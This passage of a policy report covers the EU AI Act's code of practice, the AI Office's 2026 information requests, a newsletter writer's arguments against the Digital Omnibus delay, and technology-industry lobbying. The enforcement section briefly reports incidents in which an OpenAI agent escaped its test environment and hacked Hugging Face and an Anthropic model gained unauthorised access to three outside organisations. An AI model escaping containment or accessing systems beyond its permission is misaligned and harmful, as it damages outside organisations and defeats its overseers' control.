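Benifei, the first to sign the MEPs' letter in March, accepted the final version. MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025) reports that he and Michael McNamara, co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the AI Act, called it a "compromise that retains core protections". They were more worried about how the Commission would apply it. Benifei's approval carries some weight because he had complained so publicly about the previous draft, although by July the only alternative may have been no code at all.

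### Who signed?

The Commission confirmed the code as an official compliance tool on 1 August 2025. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counts 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025).

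Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the code. Stieffatre reports in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI code of practice* that xAI called the rest "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as overreach.

### What has the Commission enforced since August 2026?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission publicly confirmed them on 1 September. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published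 a summary of their training data, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, but the AI Office still asked them for more information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests followed incidents over the summer in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

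On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that providers needed "to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have done either yet, or to have fined a provider, and legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents.

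## Why does Scott doubt the case for loosening the AI Act?

Scott argued in his November 2025 newsletter that digital regulation was not what held European technology companies back. Later that month, the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package to loosen EU rules on data protection and AI. Scott expected the package to do little for the economy because it would leave the real obstacles in place.

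The "Jekyll and Hyde" in Scott's title refers to two plans that he thought conflicted. On 18 November, France and Germany were to host a summit in Berlin on "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on US technology. Governments there would discuss using public money and contracts to build up European suppliers. He expected the Commission to cut regulation a day later in the name of growth. EU policymakers said the two plans complemented each other, but Scott wrote, "I don't buy that".

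### Scott's argument

The Commission took its reasons for simplifying the rules from a report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. Scott said Draghi had, "without much evidence", named Europe's complex digital rulebook as a major cause of its failure to compete with the US and China. The dates support Scott on the AI Act. Draghi published his report in September 2024, a month after the law came into force and before any of its requirements applied, so the law can hardly have caused the gap he described. Companies may have invested less because they expected strict rules, but that is hard to show.

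Scott also thought that few European companies would face "the most stringent parts" of the AI Act, but he didn't say which parts he meant. He was right if he meant the duties for models large enough to carry systemic risk, because very few European companies train them. However, the Commission left those duties unchanged and proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which can apply to any company that sells hiring software or builds AI into a machine. The Commission estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk, which could still include a small company's only product.

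He made a similar point about the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. He accepted that the law made it harder for bigger European companies to compete, but he had seen little evidence that it burdened small ones, almost none of which face the strictest oversight. He conceded more than he seemed to notice, because European governments want their startups to grow into bigger companies, which would then face the same difficulty.

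Scott thought the real problem was that generations of EU policymakers had failed to create a working digital single market, in which a company could draw on talent and money from the whole continent. He thought this was what held back countries such as Portugal and Sweden, and that cutting digital rules would not fix it. He therefore expected Europe to stay third behind the US and China.

Even if Scott is right about the main obstacle, simpler rules could help a little. His argument works well against politicians who present deregulation as the answer to Europe's weak growth, but less well against someone who only claims that certain duties cost more than they are worth.

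Scott aimed nearly all of this criticism at EU policymakers. He mocked national leaders for repeating talking points about AI, and said that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had made clear that her priority was growth. He didn't say that lobbyists had persuaded any of them. His later explanations were also mostly political. In March 2026, Scott linked the EU's new approach to digital policy to the deregulatory mood after Draghi's report, the dominance of the centre-right, and the greater urgency of Ukraine and trade. In December 2025 he had also told paying subscribers that US pressure was not the reason for the EU's new stance on technology, according to his summary in Scott (2026), *What will happen in tech policy during 2026?*

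Scott does not defend every EU rule. In February 2026, he wrote that parts of the EU's revamped digital rulebook had been less successful than many had hoped.

### The case for a delay

Draghi's reasoning was closer to Scott's than the newsletter suggests. Draghi also complained about a fragmented single market, and he saw regulation as part of that problem. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that young companies ran into inconsistent and restrictive rules whenever they tried to expand. These numbers show that the system is complicated, but they don't measure how much it slows growth. In a speech in September 2025, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

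Some opponents of the AI Act did estimate its cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, claimed the law would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches corporate power, points out that large technology companies fund the think tank. The estimate also dates from 2021, before negotiators had settled what the law would require.

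In July 2025, the heads of 46 European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause in an open letter. They wanted time to implement the law and for the EU to simplify it further. Mensch signed too, although his company, Mistral, also signed the Code of Practice that summer. The letter makes it hard to argue that only US companies wanted the delay. It also shows that some large European manufacturers expected the AI Act to affect them, contrary to what Scott's argument implies.

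In 2026, Mensch claimed that regulation favours large firms. Paperwork does burden small companies more, but that is a better argument for giving them lighter rules than for a general delay, which also helps Google and Microsoft.

The Commission had a more practical reason, which was that the technical standards were late. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, and the standards are supposed to turn them into specific tests and procedures. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching requirement. European standards bodies were due to finish this work in 2025 but didn't. Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, adds that some countries had not yet set up a lead regulator. Even a company that supported the law could have struggled to find out what it had to do by August 2026.

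Scott did not discuss standards in his November edition. His argument concerns whether regulation explains Europe's weak growth, so it does not address whether companies can comply on time.

The argument for waiting until the standards are ready has a weakness, because waiting would give the companies that help write them less reason to hurry. Private bodies write the standards, and SOMO says industry often dominates those bodies. SOMO gives no evidence that companies deliberately slowed the work.

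The Commission was slow to accept the case for a delay, at least in public. On 4 July 2025, after Virkkunen and some national ministers had already supported the idea, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU keeps buying time on AI Act's potential pause* that the Commission was openly undecided by October. It proposed the delay six weeks later. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and MEPs regretted the retreat from rules the EU had adopted only a year before.

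### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission's package contained two proposed laws, one of which, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. The proposal mainly changed when the rules would start and who would enforce them. It did not change which systems were high-risk or what their providers had to do, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

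The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to when standards or other guidance became available, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission's proposal to revise the EU's AI rules* explains. It would decide when there was enough guidance, and the rules would apply some months later. If it never made that decision, the rules would start on fixed final dates. Parliament and Council removed this mechanism and kept only fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

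| Rules | Original start | Commission proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Once standards or guidance are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Once standards or guidance are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No delay | No delay |
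| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No delay | No delay |

Companies now have a date they can plan for, but it is the latest one the Commission proposed. The rules are delayed by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for products. They will then apply even if the standards are unfinished, which removes the incentive to finish the standards slowly.

EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council statement that the EU's diplomatic service published, lists other changes in the adopted law. Governments have until August 2027 to set up "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, although the Commission can add AI safety requirements under the machinery law. For medical devices, toys and some other products, the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where other EU laws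 already contain similar ones.

Parliament and Council also made some rules stricter. They added the ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and they shortened the extra time providers had to start marking AI-generated content. Companies got less relief beyond the delay than many had expected, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026).

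### Scott's two forecasts

In December 2024, Scott predicted that AI lobbying would "finally start to pay off" in 2025. He was probably right, but the prediction was vague. He was writing about digital policymaking around the world and did not say what would count as success. In Brussels, the drafters weakened the Code of Practice in March 2025, and in November the Commission proposed the delay that companies had asked for. The delay did not become law until 2026, but Scott had predicted only that lobbying would "start to pay off". "Finally" is harder to defend, because negotiators had already accepted several of the companies' requests in 2023.

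Scott's second forecast was more specific. In November 2025, he mentioned rumours that the EU would shelve parts of the AI Act, but he didn't believe them. He predicted "a more protracted roll-out" that would give European companies more time, which describes the adopted law well. The law's treatment of machinery comes closest to shelving, but the Commission can still bring in similar requirements through another law. The forecast was not especially bold, since the Commission had been considering a pause for months.

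In June 2026, Scott reviewed two years of his newsletters for mistakes and listed neither forecast among them. He did admit paying too little attention to new AI rules outside the West, including a Brazilian bill similar to the AI Act. He also wrote that the EU had "rolled back" its approach through the Omnibus. That goes further than the slower roll-out he had predicted, and it fits the adopted law less well, since most of the high-risk requirements are still due to apply.

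### What technology companies spend on lobbying

Scott reported alongside the chart in his November 2025 edition that technology companies had spent $174 million lobbying the EU institutions in the latest 12 months, about a third more than in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compiled the figures from the EU's register of lobbyists. Their report *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) gives the increase in euros, from €113 million to €151 million.

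These totals cover all of the digital industry's lobbying, including on competition law, privacy and online safety, so they don't show how much companies spent on the AI Act or whether AI accounts for the increase.

The two groups published a new total for all industries in June 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *From potato chips to silicon chips* reports that businesses would spend at least €381.7 million on EU lobbying in 2026, 7.8% more than in 2025, and puts the digital sector among the biggest spenders. Eydlin (2026), in *Ausgaben für Lobbyarbeit in der EU stark gestiegen*, gives the same total for 2025. By SOMO's count, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025.

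Since the 2024 European election, Google has had 302 meetings with MEPs and Commission officials, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, according to a Financial Times count reported in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026). No European company has had as many. The count includes meetings on all subjects.

SOMO reports that Apple funds Scott's employer, the Atlantic Council, which invited the EU's justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner discussion with the company in September 2021. The Atlantic Council told SOMO that it aimed to bring together senior policymakers, industry leaders and experts. Scott joined three years later, and he opposed what the technology industry wanted when he argued against the Omnibus.

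### Did the Omnibus follow the lobbyists' requests?

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the Commission's proposal with position papers from technology companies and their trade associations. They found three main matches on the AI Act.

The first was the delay. The trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope had both asked for the rules to start at least 12 months after the publication of standards or guidance. The Commission's proposal also tied the start to standards and guidance. Meta wanted to pause both implementation and enforcement so that the EU could make "meaningful reforms".

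The second match concerned a public database. The AI Act lets a company decide that a system used in a listed sensitive area is not high-risk, but the company must then register the system there. The Commission proposed deleting that duty. Dot Europe, another trade association, had asked for the same change, and DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration altogether. Daniel Leufer of Access Now called the result "the biggest, most ridiculous loophole in the AI Act". His objection is strong because, without registration, a regulator may never learn that a company has exempted itself.

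The third was about sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health. The AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. Google asked the Commission to extend this permission to all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the campaigners say the proposal extended it to all AI systems.

The matches are close, but similar positions do not prove influence. The campaigners chose points on which the Commission agreed with the industry and did not count the requests the Commission refused, so their comparison can't show how often lobbying worked. They were more careful on one part of the privacy proposals, where they concluded that insurers had probably been more influential than technology companies.

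The adopted law also gave companies less than the proposal would have. Parliament and Council refused to make the delay depend on standards. They also seem to have kept some version of the registration duty, since Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) records changes to a registration requirement for providers. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, although the 46 chief executives had wanted to pause those too.

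Lobbying continued while Parliament considered the package. By January 2026, Meta had met far-right MEPs 38 times in the current term, compared with once in the whole previous term, according to the campaigners. It met four of them in one week of December, and most of those meetings were listed as being about the Omnibus. In October 2026, a large industry campaign was still targeting the other half of the package, on data protection, according to *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026).

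Some people who wanted looser rules were disappointed. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), whose author thinks the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only bought time. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, also says a delay is not a solution, and that the Omnibus may have made the rules more complicated.

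"Cosmetic" is a fair description of the changes to what the law will eventually require of most high-risk systems, but it fits the delay less well. Under the original timetable, the rules on hiring software would have protected someone applying for a job in early 2027, and now they won't. The extra months also give companies time to ask for further changes, which the campaigners say technology lobbyists were already doing in January 2026.
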